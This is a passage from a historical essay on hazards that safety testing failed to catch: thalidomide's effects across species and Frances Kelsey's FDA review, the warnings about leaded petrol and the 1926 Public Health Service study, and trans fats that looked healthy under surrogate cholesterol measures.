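Nobody gave thalidomide to a pregnant animal before it went on sale. Grünenthal says it tested the drug by the standards of the time, and Vargesson considers it unclear whether anyone could have prevented the disaster.

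At least one rival product had gone through such a test. In 1954 Frank Berger, of the American firm Wallace Laboratories, published a study of the sedative meprobamate. He fed it to three groups of 20 rats at different doses for 15 months and left two more groups untreated. He mated the animals in the twelfth week and found the newborns normal. Botting, who wrote partly to answer opponents of animal research, uses this study to reject the defence that companies of the period did not test drugs on pregnant animals. This one study shows that a company could run such a test, though not that the practice was standard. Grünenthal had a particular reason to run one, since it recommended its drug for use in pregnancy.

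Many people believed the placenta protected the fetus from whatever the mother took. *Substance Use and Pregnancy During the 20th Century*, from Drug Policy Facts, credits thalidomide with helping to destroy this belief, but there was evidence against it before 1961. Some women who took hormones to prevent a miscarriage had given birth to girls with partly masculine features, and German measles in early pregnancy was known to cause birth defects. A company that read this work would have had no reason to expect missing limbs, but it could not have safely assumed that a sedative would not reach the fetus.

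If Grünenthal had copied Berger's study, it would have used rats, and the results might have been misleading. Developmental Biology Online's *Thalidomide as a Teratogen* states that pregnant rats and mice given the drug do not produce malformed pups. Botting cites a few experiments from 1962 onwards that did find malformed rats, but more often the embryos died and the mother reabsorbed them. About 20 papers in the two years after the withdrawal reported smaller litters or traces of lost embryos.

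The result would therefore have depended on how carefully researchers examined the animals. A researcher who waited for the birth and examined the surviving pups could easily have passed the drug, especially since rats tend to eat deformed young. One who opened the womb the day before birth could have counted the places where embryos had died. One team found twice as many defects by staining the skeletons.

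The harm was clearer in rabbits. In April 1962, five months after the withdrawal, Somers reported that rabbits given thalidomide had produced young with shortened front legs. He used 150 milligrams per kilogram, far more than people took, but the peak level in the rabbits' blood was only about three times that of a patient on a normal dose. He later got the same effect with 30 milligrams per kilogram.

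Even a rabbit study could have missed the hazard if researchers had prepared the drug badly. Thalidomide breaks down quickly in alkaline solutions, so researchers who dissolved it that way were injecting harmless remnants. One team reported no defects in rabbits in 1966, then accepted that its method had destroyed much of the drug.

British experts later recommended that companies test new drugs on pregnant rabbits as well as on rats or mice, at three doses, and count dead embryos as well as malformed ones. Botting has no doubt that these tests would have caught thalidomide. That is probably right, but the experts designed them after learning from thalidomide which animals to use. A laboratory in the 1950s had the equipment to find the harm but much less reason to choose the right method. If Grünenthal had run one ordinary rat study and seen healthy pups, it could have advertised the drug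 as tested in pregnancy.

### Why rats and people differ

Biologists needed another half-century to explain the difference. In 2010 Ito and colleagues showed that thalidomide binds to cereblon, a protein that helps cells mark other proteins for destruction. According to *Thalidomide Inhibits Human iPSC Mesendoderm Differentiation*, the part of cereblon that holds the drug in mice and rats differs from the human version in two places, which interferes with the drug's effect.

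In 2018 two research groups found that human cells destroy a protein called SALL4 when thalidomide is present. SALL4 controls other genes as an embryo develops, and people who inherit a faulty SALL4 gene can be born with some of the defects that thalidomide causes. Donovan, An and colleagues (2018), in *Thalidomide promotes degradation of SALL4*, found that rodents differ from people in both SALL4 and cereblon, and that either difference can make a species resistant to the drug. *Molecular Mechanisms of the Teratogenic Effects of Thalidomide* reports that the second group saw SALL4 disappear in rabbit fetuses.

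Humans are far more sensitive to thalidomide than mice are. *Comparative Genomics Identifies Putative Interspecies Mechanisms* gives 0.5 milligrams per kilogram as a dose that harms human embryos, while mice given 4,000 did not develop the typical defects. Toxicologists usually allow for differences between species by setting the human limit well below the dose that is safe for animals, often by a factor of 100. Dividing the mouse dose by 8,000 would still have given a dose that harms human embryos.

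A positive control would not have exposed the problem either. A positive control is a group known to have the harm, included to check that a test can detect it. A laboratory could have given some rats a chemical already known to damage embryos, seen malformed pups and concluded that its method worked. But rodents resist thalidomide because of the particular proteins it acts on, so the laboratory could have learned little about thalidomide from their response to another chemical.

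The explanation is still incomplete. Chickens and zebrafish share one of the rodents' changes in cereblon, yet thalidomide damages their limbs or fins. *Structural bases of IMiD selectivity that emerges by 5-hydroxythalidomide* names two other proteins, PLZF and p63, that may also be involved. A fuller account might explain why rat embryos often died even though their SALL4 should not have been degraded.

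### Why doctors noticed within a few years

Thalidomide was on general sale for about four years before doctors identified the harm. Jan Vandenbroucke, an epidemiologist, attributes the discovery to the defect being both striking and rare. His article for the James Lind Library, *Thalidomide: an unanticipated adverse effect* (2003), contrasts thalidomide with diethylstilboestrol (DES), a hormone that doctors prescribed to pregnant women. DES caused a rare vaginal cancer in some of their daughters, and the link emerged some two decades after the pregnancies, when one patient's mother suggested it.

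Suppose 100 women at a hospital with 4,000 births a year take a new drug in early pregnancy, and it harms three of their babies. If the babies are born without arms, which normally happens in 1 in 100,000 births, the hospital would normally expect one case every 25 years. The probability of three or more in a single year by chance is about 1 in 100,000. The doctors will look for a cause at once, as McBride did.

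Suppose instead that the drug causes three miscarriages, and that 15% of pregnancies miscarry anyway. The 100 women will have about 18 miscarriages, when doctors would have expected 15. Chance alone produces 18 or more about one time in four, so even a doctor who kept a careful list would have no reason to worry. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need to compare about 2,400 women who took the drug with 2,400 similar women who did not.

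| | Missing limbs | Miscarriage |
|---|---|---|
| Usual rate | 1 in 100,000 births | 15 in 100 pregnancies |
| Cases expected without the drug | 0.04 a year in the whole hospital | 15 among the 100 women |
| Extra cases caused by the drug | 3 | 3 |
| Probability of seeing at least that many by chance | about 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 4 |

If thalidomide had affected people as it usually affects rats, by killing embryos instead of deforming them, doctors might have prescribed it for many more years. It probably did cause many miscarriages, though nobody knows how many. It also damaged hearts and kidneys, and Vargesson notes evidence of higher rates of autism and epilepsy among survivors. Investigators found these other injuries because they had already traced the missing limbs to the drug.

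### What Frances Kelsey asked for

In September 1960 the American company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency the month before, because her supervisors thought a sleeping pill would be easy to review. At that time a company could start selling a drug if the agency raised no objection within 60 days. Kelsey prevented this by repeatedly declaring the application incomplete.

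In an oral history for the FDA, Kelsey said she first objected to thalidomide because Merrell made glowing claims based on about thirty doctors' reports, most of which were closer to testimonials than studies. Her account is more modest than popular ones, which sometimes credit her with foreseeing the birth defects. The agency's chemist also found problems, and its pharmacologist asked whether the animals had absorbed the drug. Kelsey's husband Ellis, also a pharmacologist, read some of the material and mocked the claim that thalidomide had no lethal dose, writing in a memo, "No other substance can make that claim" (quoted in Essinger and Koutzenko, 2019, *How one woman prevented a pharmaceutical disaster*).

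Early in 1961 Kelsey came across a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from Leslie Florence, a Scottish doctor who had seen nerve damage in four patients on thalidomide. The damage didn't seem to her like a side effect of a simple sleeping pill, so she asked Merrell for more evidence of safety. She also thought that if a few months of the drug could injure an adult's nerves, it might injure a fetus exposed for up to nine months. She and her colleagues already knew that newborns handle some drugs badly, and she had studied the effects of quinine on embryos.

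Merrell had studied the drug only in late pregnancy. It was unwilling to do a fuller study but offered to print a warning that nobody knew whether the drug was safe for pregnant women. Kelsey recalled that she and her colleagues were "not thinking in terms of absent arms or legs necessarily", and that the nerve damage worried them more. She was very surprised when Merrell telephoned on 30 November 1961 with the news from Germany.

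The warning label would have protected some women if the FDA had accepted it and let the drug go on sale. But the dangerous period starts less than three weeks after conception, when many women don't yet know they are pregnant. Kelsey's insistence on evidence worked better because it didn't depend on guessing the harm. Merrell had to show the drug was safe in pregnancy, and it had no evidence of that. The same demand can also delay a useful drug, which is one objection to the stricter law Congress passed in 1962.

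Kelsey could not stop Merrell from giving the drug away. Before 1963, a company could hand an unapproved drug to doctors for "trials" with little supervision. Tantibanchachai reports that Merrell distributed more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients, at least 207 of them pregnant. Merrell told many of the doctors that they needn't bother much with records.

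The usual count for the United States is 17 affected children. Tantibanchachai attributes all of them to the trials, but Kelsey counted ten from the trials and at least seven whose mothers got the drug overseas. US Thalidomide, a survivors' group, disputes the official figures in *The True Story of Thalidomide in the US*. Kelsey did not claim her count was complete. Doctors had handed out the tablets casually, some patients never learned what they had taken, and some women may have miscarried before they knew they were pregnant.

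## Whether the hazard was unknown or set aside: leaded fuel

The companies that put lead in petrol received several warnings about lead poisoning before they began selling the fuel, whereas nobody warned Grünenthal about missing limbs before it began selling thalidomide. The fuel companies went ahead with sales, and some drivers were still using leaded petrol in 2021.

Wentworth treats the harm from leaded petrol as one that no laboratory trial could have revealed. The European Environment Agency counts leaded petrol among the hazards for which there was enough evidence to act much sooner. Documents from the 1920s support parts of both accounts.

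### Why the companies chose lead

In a petrol engine, a piston squeezes a mixture of air and fuel vapour, and a spark ignites it. Squeezing the mixture harder gets more power from the same fuel. But if the pressure is too high, part of the mixture explodes before the flame reaches it. Drivers hear this as a knock, and it can damage the engine.

General Motors (GM) looked for a cure for engine knock at its laboratories in Dayton, Ohio, from 1916 to 1921. Charles Kettering ran the company's research, and Thomas Midgley led the search. They found several substances that worked. *ETHYL*, a critical history of leaded petrol (Kovarik, 2005), dates the discovery of tetraethyl lead's effect to 9 December 1921. Two to four grams of the liquid, a cent's worth, stopped the knock in a gallon of petrol.

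Ethyl alcohol worked just as well, but it had to make up 10–20% of the fuel. The Ford Motor Company reported in 1925 that alcohol cost 10 to 20 cents a gallon to produce. An oil company using it would also have had to buy up to a fifth of its fuel from someone else. Midgley calculated in 1923 that leaded petrol could take 20% of the American market and earn 3 cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year.

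Midgley publicly told chemists in April 1925 that science knew of no other material that could do what lead did in fuel. Yet he had noted in a 1922 paper that alcohol and benzene reduced knock. GM's partner Standard Oil was also selling a benzene blend that one of its executives privately rated as equal or superior to leaded petrol. Kettering claimed only that such substances could not solve the problem for the great volume of ordinary fuel. It is hard to judge now whether anyone could have supplied enough alcohol or benzene for the whole country, but the companies knew that substitutes existed.

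Midgley's team compared additives by how well they stopped knock and how much they cost. Lead's effect on the human body did not change either score, so GM's search neither favoured nor avoided a poison. In this respect leaded petrol differs from the watered milk and the contaminated heparin, where the dangerous substance got the product through its test.

### Warnings before the first sale

In 1922 worried scientists at Harvard, Yale and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology contacted Kettering and Midgley. Charles Kraus, a chemist who had worked on tetraethyl lead for years, called it "a creeping and malicious poison" and said it had killed a member of his dissertation committee. The US Public Health Service wrote to ask whether leaded petrol might be a serious menace to public health. Midgley replied on 30 December that the company had considered the problem very seriously, "although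 no actual experimental data has been taken". Sales began on 1 February 1923.

The men who made the additive were the first to suffer. In October 1924, workers at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate and became violent, and some were put in straitjackets. Kovarik gives the number of deaths there as five in one passage and seven in another, while *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* (Angrand, Collins and colleagues, 2022) gives five. Kovarik also counts ten deaths at a DuPont factory and at least two in Dayton. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned the fuel.

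The companies replied that only the concentrated liquid was dangerous. Midgley poured some over his hands in front of reporters. He also cited the lack of reported illness at more than 10,000 filling stations and garages that had handled the diluted product for over a year, but nobody had systematically looked for any.

GM had also paid the US Bureau of Mines to expose animals to exhaust from leaded petrol, under a contract that let the company control the release of the results. The bureau announced that the danger of lead building up in the streets seemed remote. Alice Hamilton, a Harvard doctor and the country's leading expert on industrial poisons, objected that the experimenters had kept the cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust accumulate.

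Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, made two very different predictions about leaded petrol. In October 1924 he told newspapers that a single faulty car on Fifth Avenue could cause poisoning and mania among people along the street. Nothing like this happened. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* (Mielke, 2018) quotes at length a speech he gave the following April, in which he said that lead poisoning would develop "so insidiously" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. The second prediction was largely right, but an official who heard both in 1925 had no easy way to tell which to believe.

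The companies suspended sales in May 1925. Later that month the Surgeon General, who headed the Public Health Service, held a conference in Washington. The attendees asked him to appoint seven medical and scientific experts, who were to report by the start of January if possible. Reid Hunt of Harvard, who had privately warned GM in 1922, was one of the seven.

### What the 1926 study did

The U.S. Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926) reports that, because time was short, the investigators looked for people who had already used the fuel for a long time. They found them in Dayton and Cincinnati, where some companies still had supplies. Doctors examined 252 men in five groups. Two groups drove cars for much of the working day, and another two worked in garages, at filling stations or on delivery trucks. In each pair, one group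 used or handled ordinary petrol and the other leaded.

The fifth group was a positive control, to check that the examinations could detect lead's effects. Its 61 men came from two factories where lead dust had poisoned many workers, but all were still well enough to work.

The doctor in charge took each man's work history, gave him a random number and removed any badge that might reveal his employer. The other three doctors and the laboratory staff knew the men only by their numbers. (At one of the lead factories the hazard was obvious to everyone, so there the doctors also examined some men who did not work with lead.)

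The investigators relied mainly on three measurements. Chemists measured lead in the men's faeces as a sign of how much they were taking in. Technicians looked for stippled red blood cells, which show small dots when stained and can indicate that the body has absorbed lead. They searched each slide for 90 minutes before declaring it clear. The doctors also built a device to measure the strength of the muscles that lift the wrist and fingers, which lead can weaken.

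The table combines the counts of stippling and poisoning with figures for lead in faeces from the Surgeon General's committee report (1926). "High" means more than 0.3 milligrams of lead per gram of ash, and the percentages cover the roughly 200 men who gave samples.

| Group | Men | Definite stippling | High lead in faeces | Judged to have lead poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers, ordinary petrol | 36 | 4 (11%) | 6% | 0 |
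| Drivers, leaded petrol | 77 | 9 (12%) | 2% | 0 |
| Garage and petrol workers, ordinary petrol | 21 | 5 (24%) | 6% | 0 |
| Garage and petrol workers, leaded petrol | 57 | 26 (46%) | 15% | 0 |
| Lead factory workers | 61 | 57 (93%) | 83% | 14 |

The committee found no difference between drivers who used leaded petrol and drivers who didn't. Garage workers who handled it had more stippling in their red blood cells and more lead in their faeces than those who didn't, and the committee thought the fuel was probably responsible. With only 21 men in the comparison group, chance could produce a difference in stippling that large about one time in ten.

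The factory workers also showed that the muscle test was useless. They were no weaker for their weight than the drivers who used ordinary petrol. Without this group, the investigators might have taken the normal strength of the garage workers as evidence that leaded petrol was safe.

The investigators realised that people who had fallen ill might have left their jobs, so they asked every man in confidence about rumours of injuries. The petrol workers and drivers had heard only a few, which proved unfounded. For example, some people blamed the fuel for the death of a filling-station attendant who had died of appendicitis. Everyone who had worked at the lead factories for any length of time knew of repeated poisonings.

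### What the clean result left open

The study found no definite case of lead poisoning among the 134 men who drove or worked with leaded petrol. By the rule of three, the true rate could have been as high as 3/134, or about 2.2%. If the doctors would have recognised only one case in four, that upper limit rises to about 9%.

One man's diagnosis was uncertain. He filled 50 to 70 cars a night in a garage with almost no ventilation, and a hose had soaked him with leaded petrol twelve days before his examination. His field of vision had narrowed slightly. He also reported drowsiness, twitching arms, and pins and needles, which had all started before the accident. The investigators found no evidence that lead was the cause, and he had also breathed a lot of carbon monoxide. If he did have lead poisoning, the ceiling would be about 3.5% even with perfect detection.

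These limits apply only to poisoning that a doctor could recognise in an adult man after about two years. The study included no women or children, and the doctors asked the men about their memory but did not test their intelligence. Leaded petrol had never made up more than 5% of sales in either city, so nobody in the study had lived in a place where most cars used it. The clean result therefore put no limit on the harm that decades of mass use could do to children.

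The committee had little evidence about exposure in the street. According to Kovarik, Hunt made a very tentative estimate from a test at the laboratory of the Ethyl Corporation, the company that GM and Standard Oil had set up to sell the additive. In that test, 70% of the lead seemed to stay in the engine and another 15% ended up in the oil. Kovarik argues that only a new engine could store lead like this. Independent researchers who measured city air in the 1960s found far more lead than Hunt had estimated.

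The committee concluded that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol, provided that regulations controlled its sale and use. But it said that its study was small and short, and that conditions might be very different if the fuel became widespread. It added that longer experience might show that even slight storage of lead in the body could eventually cause "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character". It wrote that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and urged the Surgeon General to ask Congress for money to continue it.

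The Public Health Service then proposed regulations that included a programme of regular examinations for at least 40 of the men who mixed the additive into petrol. The additive's distributor would choose the men, with advice from the health service. The programme would not have covered people who merely lived near traffic.

### Research paid for by the industry

For the next forty years, most research on leaded petrol came from a laboratory that the lead industry funded at the University of Cincinnati. The laboratory's director, Robert Kehoe, was also the medical director of the Ethyl Corporation.

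Kehoe argued that people had always had lead in their bodies and that the body could get rid of it as fast as it came in. He had volunteers eat or breathe measured amounts of lead for months or years. He concluded that lead did no harm below 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood (µg/dL) in adults or 60 in children, and that the public was well below those levels. But those thresholds were the levels at which a doctor could see symptoms, so Kehoe was treating the absence of visible illness as the absence of harm.

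Kehoe also had no lead-free people to use as a comparison. The 1926 study had found lead in every faecal sample from ten government laboratory workers with no known exposure. This showed that some lead was normal in an American city. Kehoe took it to be natural, although it could have come from pipes, paint, food tins or other products.

Kenneth Bridbord and David Hanson later drafted the first federal rule to reduce lead in petrol for health reasons. In *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (2009), they recall that the industry was the main supporter of research on lead and health, and that some scientists could not publish without its approval. Few people therefore had both the money and the freedom to look for harm below Kehoe's threshold. Most of the relevant studies before the early 1970s favoured the industry, though its influence doesn't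 prove any particular result wrong.

One early study found signs of such harm. In 1943 Randolph Byers reported behaviour problems in 20 children who had been poisoned by lead. Kovarik writes that lead industry officials offered Byers research money and, when he refused, threatened to sue. Byers did not continue the work.

### How researchers found the harm

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came to the subject by accident while measuring lead in meteorites to work out the age of the Earth. Lead from the air, the water and his own hair kept contaminating his samples, so he had to build an exceptionally clean laboratory. He then realised that earlier researchers had mistaken modern contamination for the natural background level of lead.

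In 1965 Patterson wrote that the air of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times the natural amount of lead, and that people were suffering "severe chronic lead insult". Kehoe reviewed the paper before publication and called Patterson woefully ignorant, but recommended publishing it so that other scientists could demolish it. Measurements of Arctic ice and deep-sea sediments later confirmed that lead had increased enormously since the industrial revolution. Mielke notes that before the 1940s no instrument could measure such small amounts of lead accurately enough for this kind of work.

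Patterson had shown that modern lead levels were unnatural, but not that they made anyone ill. The psychiatrist Herbert Needleman looked for subtler damage. Lead stays in the blood for only about a month, but teeth keep a record of past exposure, so he and his colleagues collected milk teeth from some 2,500 schoolchildren. They published their results in 1979, and *Lead exposure and the 2010 achievement test scores of children* (Strayhorn and Strayhorn, 2012) summarises them. Among children with no symptoms of lead poisoning, those with more lead in their teeth did worse on intelligence tests and behaved worse at school, even after the researchers allowed for differences such as family income and social class. A scientist who worked with the lead industry accused Needleman of manipulating his data, but official inquiries cleared him.

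An observational study like this can't rule out every other difference between the children, but researchers in many places found similar results. Strayhorn and Strayhorn cite estimates from several studies of a loss of 1 to 5 IQ points for every 10 µg/dL of lead in the blood. In the mid-1970s the average American child under six had about 16.5 µg/dL, according to Kovarik.

No parent or doctor could notice that a child had lost three IQ points, but the same loss across a population leaves many more children with very low scores. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about 2.3% of children normally score below 70. If the average falls to 97, the share rises to 3.6%, which is 13,000 more children in every million.

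A study of about 400 exposed children and 400 similar unexposed ones would have had an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference in IQ. Psychologists had intelligence tests in the 1920s, but hardly any children had yet grown up with leaded petrol. Fifty years later, its mass use had left almost no unexposed children for the simplest control group. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* (Chen, Gazze and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey from 1976 to 1980 in which 99.8% of young American children had more than 5 µg/dL of lead in their blood, a level at which the WHO now recommends action. Researchers could still compare children with more lead to children with less.

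Removing lead from petrol provided another kind of evidence. Average blood lead in the United States fell by more than 90% between 1976 and 1995, and the yearly falls closely matched the reductions in fuel lead. Angrand and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of 17 studies on five continents, in which the typical correlation between lead in petrol and lead in blood was 0.94. They reviewed 38 more reports and found that blood lead had fallen in every country they examined after lead was removed from petrol.

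Any two things that fall steadily over the same years will correlate, and governments were also removing lead from paint and plumbing. In Christchurch, New Zealand, blood lead fell for six years while the lead in petrol stayed the same. In Mumbai, a more informative exception, the lead in each litre of petrol roughly halved but blood lead hardly changed. Petrol sales had roughly doubled, so cars were emitting about as much lead as before.

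### Why lead left petrol

The United States had two separate reasons to remove lead from petrol. After Congress passed the Clean Air Act of 1970, carmakers chose catalytic converters to clean exhaust. Lead ruins the metal surfaces inside a converter, so new cars needed unleaded petrol whether or not lead harmed anyone. In December 1973, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also issued a rule to protect health by reducing the lead in the remaining leaded petrol.

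Opponents said the health rule was unnecessary because catalytic converters would eventually end the use of leaded petrol. Bridbord and Hanson replied that old cars would keep burning it for years, that engineers might invent a converter that tolerated lead, and that many other countries did not require converters. Some opponents also feared that the substitutes for lead would cause cancer.

The Ethyl Corporation sued, and in 1974 a panel of judges rejected the EPA's rule as arbitrary. The full appeals court reversed that decision in 1976, holding that the law allowed the agency to act as a precaution without proof of harm. The EPA won the right to regulate three years before Needleman published his main result. American petrol contained an average of 2.2 grams of lead per gallon in 1973, and by 1986 the limit was 0.1 grams. Algeria was the last country to stop using leaded petrol in cars,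 in 2021, though some small aircraft still use it.

*Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* (Ritter, 2026) cites an estimate by McFarland and colleagues that Americans now living have lost about 824 million IQ points to leaded petrol, or roughly 2.6 points per person. The first national survey of blood lead began only in 1976, so researchers have to infer older people's childhood levels from other evidence, such as petrol sales. They also have to separate the effect of petrol from that of paint and assume how many IQ points are lost for a given amount of lead. The range in Strayhorn and Strayhorn, from 1 to 5 points per 10 µg/dL, could by itself change the total fivefold.

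### How well the case fits Wentworth's argument

Leaded petrol is a poor example of a danger that nobody thought to ask about. The Public Health Service asked about it in writing before sales began, and Midgley admitted that he had no data. Henderson then predicted that the harm would come on too slowly for people to notice, and the committee warned of the same kind of harm in its report. In Wentworth's story about the fusion generator, by contrast, the owner never thinks to ask whether it could become a bomb.

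Wentworth's point about laboratory trials is better supported. The warnings concerned lead poisoning in general, and none of those described here mentioned a small loss of intelligence in millions of children. A careful blind study with a positive control missed this harm because it appeared in people the study did not include, after a longer time and with much wider use. GM could have advertised the result if it had paid for the same study in 1922.

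But the harm did not have to stay hidden for half a century. By the 1940s, scientists had instruments that could measure traces of lead, and Byers had found a reason to study children. If public investigation had continued as the committee wanted, it could have used those instruments to study children a generation before Needleman did. Instead, an employee of the company that sold the additive led the research.

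## Whether a stand-in measure can be trusted: trans fats and heart-rhythm drugs

Heart disease develops too slowly to be a practical test of a food, so from the 1960s doctors and food companies judged fats by measures they could get sooner, mainly saturated fat content and effect on cholesterol. Partially hydrogenated vegetable oil has less saturated fat than butter or beef fat, so it seemed healthier. But it also contains trans fats, which are probably at least as bad for the heart as saturated fat.

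### How hydrogen makes oil solid

Fats consist mostly of fatty acids, which are chains of carbon atoms with hydrogen atoms along the sides. In a saturated fatty acid, the carbon atoms hold as much hydrogen as they can. These chains are straight and pack closely together, which is why fats rich in them, such as butter and lard, are solid at room temperature. An unsaturated fatty acid has at least one double bond between neighbouring carbon atoms, so it has less hydrogen. In natural vegetable oils, nearly all the double bonds have a form called cis, which bends the chain. Bent chains pack less closely, so the oils stay liquid.

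The German chemist Wilhelm Normann learned to harden oils with hydrogen gas in the early 1900s, according to *Artificial Trans Fat* by the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), an American consumer group. Manufacturers heat the oil with a metal catalyst, and hydrogen turns some of the double bonds into single ones. Completing the process produces a hard, fully saturated fat, so manufacturers usually stopped partway to get a softer one. But some double bonds open on the catalyst and close again without gaining hydrogen, many of them in the trans form, which leaves the fatty acid chain nearly straight. Trans fats make up 25–45% of partially hydrogenated oil on average, according to WHO's *Trans fat* (2024).

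Procter & Gamble began selling Crisco, a lard substitute made from cottonseed oil, in 1911. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Shining the Spotlight on Trans Fats* lists reasons for bakers and restaurants to like such products: they spoiled slowly, cost less than many solid animal fats, and could be heated repeatedly in a fryer.

A firm fat needs plenty of straight fatty acid chains, which are mostly either saturated or trans. When buyers began to avoid saturated fat, trans fats let manufacturers reduce it while keeping their products firm. Manufacturers could do this without cheating, unlike the people who added melamine to milk, so trans fats are better evidence than melamine that ordinary tuning can favour a hazard. However, Crisco already contained trans fats decades before anyone worried about saturated fat.

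### Why health campaigners recommended it

Manufacturers advertised their margarines and shortenings as low in saturated fat. According to the Institute of Food Technologists' *Translating Nutrition Innovation into Practice*, no clinical research published during these products' rapid growth challenged the assumption that trans fats did not harm blood cholesterol.

Fred Kummerow, a biochemist at the University of Illinois, reported a link between trans fats and heart disease in 1957, and animal studies followed in the 1970s. In a review, Lange (2017) blames the food industry's opposition for hindering later research. But reviews commissioned by the FDA in 1976 and 1985 both concluded that partially hydrogenated oils were not harmful, so a food company that wanted independent reassurance could have found it.

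Meanwhile, campaigners were attacking saturated fat. In 1988 Phil Sokolof, an Omaha businessman who had survived a heart attack, began buying full-page newspaper advertisements headlined "The Poisoning of America!" Jaroff's *A Crusader From the Heartland* says the advertisements pictured well-known products that contained coconut or palm oil and told readers not to buy them. The Los Angeles Times' *5 More Food Companies to End Use of Tropical Oils* reported that nine large companies had agreed to stop using these oils, though many said they had begun phasing them out before his campaign. Some health officials thought tropical oils contributed too little to Americans' cholesterol to matter. *Palm oil and health*, which defends palm oil, says manufacturers replaced it with hydrogenated oils and so increased people's intake of trans fats.

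Restaurants made a similar change. In 1986 CSPI called Burger King's move to partially hydrogenated oils "a great boon to Americans' arteries", according to NPR's *The Forgotten Fascinating Saga of Crisco* (2012). In July 1990 Burger King, Wendy's and McDonald's announced that they would stop frying chips in beef fat. McDonald's had spent eight years on research and consumer testing to preserve the taste, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fast-Food Firms to Cook Fries in Vegetable Oil* (1990). The president of its American business said a small portion of chips would have less saturated fat than a glass of low-fat milk. CSPI's director of nutrition called the change "lifesaving".

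CSPI later campaigned against the oils that replaced beef fat. In *Health Advocates Tell Top Restaurants 'Get an Oil Change'*, it reported that a king-size portion of Burger King chips contained 6 grams of saturated fat and 7 grams of trans fat. Counting only the saturated fat would have missed more than half of the fat that raises cholesterol.

### What Mensink and Katan measured

Just over three weeks after the McDonald's announcement, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a trial by two Dutch nutrition scientists, Ronald Mensink and Martijn Katan. They had fed 34 women and 25 men, all healthy, three diets for three weeks each, in random order. The diets were closely matched except that 10% of the energy came from oleic acid (the main fatty acid in olive oil, with one cis bond), its trans form, or saturated fat. The participants had no break between diets. *Advances in Nutrition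 Science and Integrative Physiology* explains that the researchers had previously found that cholesterol settles within two weeks of a change in diet.

Cholesterol travels through the blood in several kinds of particle. One kind, low-density lipoprotein (LDL), can deposit it in artery walls, so people with more LDL cholesterol tend to have more heart disease, while those with more cholesterol in high-density lipoprotein (HDL) tend to have less. The table gives the average results in milligrams per decilitre of blood, with a sum and a ratio calculated from them.

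| Diet | LDL | HDL | LDL + HDL | LDL ÷ HDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oleic acid | 103 | 55 | 158 | 1.87 |
| Trans fat | 117 | 48 | 165 | 2.44 |
| Saturated fat | 121 | 55 | 176 | 2.20 |

A person who switched from the saturated diet to the trans diet would lower the sum of LDL and HDL from 176 to 165, which looks like an improvement, but 7 of those 11 points come from a loss of HDL. (A laboratory's figure for total cholesterol also includes a smaller amount in other particles.) The sum counts a fall in HDL the same as a fall in LDL, although the two have opposite associations with heart disease. The ratio of LDL to HDL rises from 2.20 to 2.44, which suggests that the switch is harmful. LDL alone falls by 4 points, so using it as the measure would also have made trans fat look slightly better.

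The dose of trans fat in the study was much higher than most people ate. The Bangor Daily News reported the researchers' estimate that if Americans replaced all their trans fat with fats like olive oil, their LDL would fall by about four points and their HDL would rise by two. "I have a hard time getting very excited about this," said Carl Orringer, a doctor at the University of Michigan. A scientist at the US Department of Agriculture took the result more seriously but wanted someone to repeat the study with lower doses.

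*Dietary trans fatty acids* (1994) describes a trial in which 58 people ate each of four diets for six weeks. Compared with a diet high in oleic acid, LDL rose by 6.0% when trans fats supplied 3.8% of energy, by 7.8% when they supplied 6.6%, and by 9.0% on a diet high in saturated fat. The effect on HDL has varied more. In *Effect of a High Intake of Conjugated Linoleic Acid on Lipoprotein Levels* (Wanders, Brouwer and colleagues, 2010), industrial trans fat lowered HDL by only about 2 points, compared with 7 in a 1990 trial, but it still raised the ratio of total to HDL cholesterol by 11.6%. Mensink, Zock and colleagues (2003) reviewed 60 trials in *Effects of dietary fatty acids and carbohydrates on the ratio of serum* and considered that ratio a more specific marker of coronary disease than LDL.

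### Heart attacks among nurses

These trials measured cholesterol, a stand-in for heart disease. To find out whether people who ate more trans fat had more heart disease, Walter Willett and colleagues at Harvard used the Nurses' Health Study, which follows a large group of American nurses. They used diet questionnaires to estimate the trans fat intake of 85,095 women who had no diagnosed heart disease, stroke, diabetes or high cholesterol in 1980. Over the next eight years, 431 of them had a heart attack or died of coronary heart disease.

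The results, published in *The Lancet* in 1993, showed that the fifth of women who ate the most trans fat had a 50% higher risk than the fifth who ate the least. The 95% confidence interval ran from 12% to 100%. The estimate changed little when the researchers adjusted for differences such as smoking and other fats in the diet.

Each fifth contained about 17,000 women. If 70 of those who ate the least trans fat developed heart disease, a 50% higher risk would mean 105 cases among those who ate the most. That is one extra case for every 490 women over eight years. Doctors would have been no more likely to notice this than a few extra miscarriages.

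But the women chose their own diets, and those who ate more biscuits and margarine may have differed in ways the researchers did not measure. People also remember their meals imperfectly, which would usually make a real link look weaker. Some women may also have switched to margarine because they were worried about their hearts. To check for this, the researchers looked at women whose margarine intake had been steady for ten years, and found a stronger link, with a 67% higher risk.

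In 1995 an expert panel commissioned by the International Life Sciences Institute, a body funded largely by food and chemical companies, called the evidence linking trans fats to heart disease inconclusive. *The Lipid–Heart Hypothesis and the Keys Equation Defined the Dietary Guidelines* reports that in the same year the American Heart Association began letting manufacturers put its healthy-heart logo on margarines containing trans fats. The WHO now says coronary heart disease is 21% more common among people who eat a lot of trans fat, a smaller increase than the nurses' study found.

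### Labels and bans

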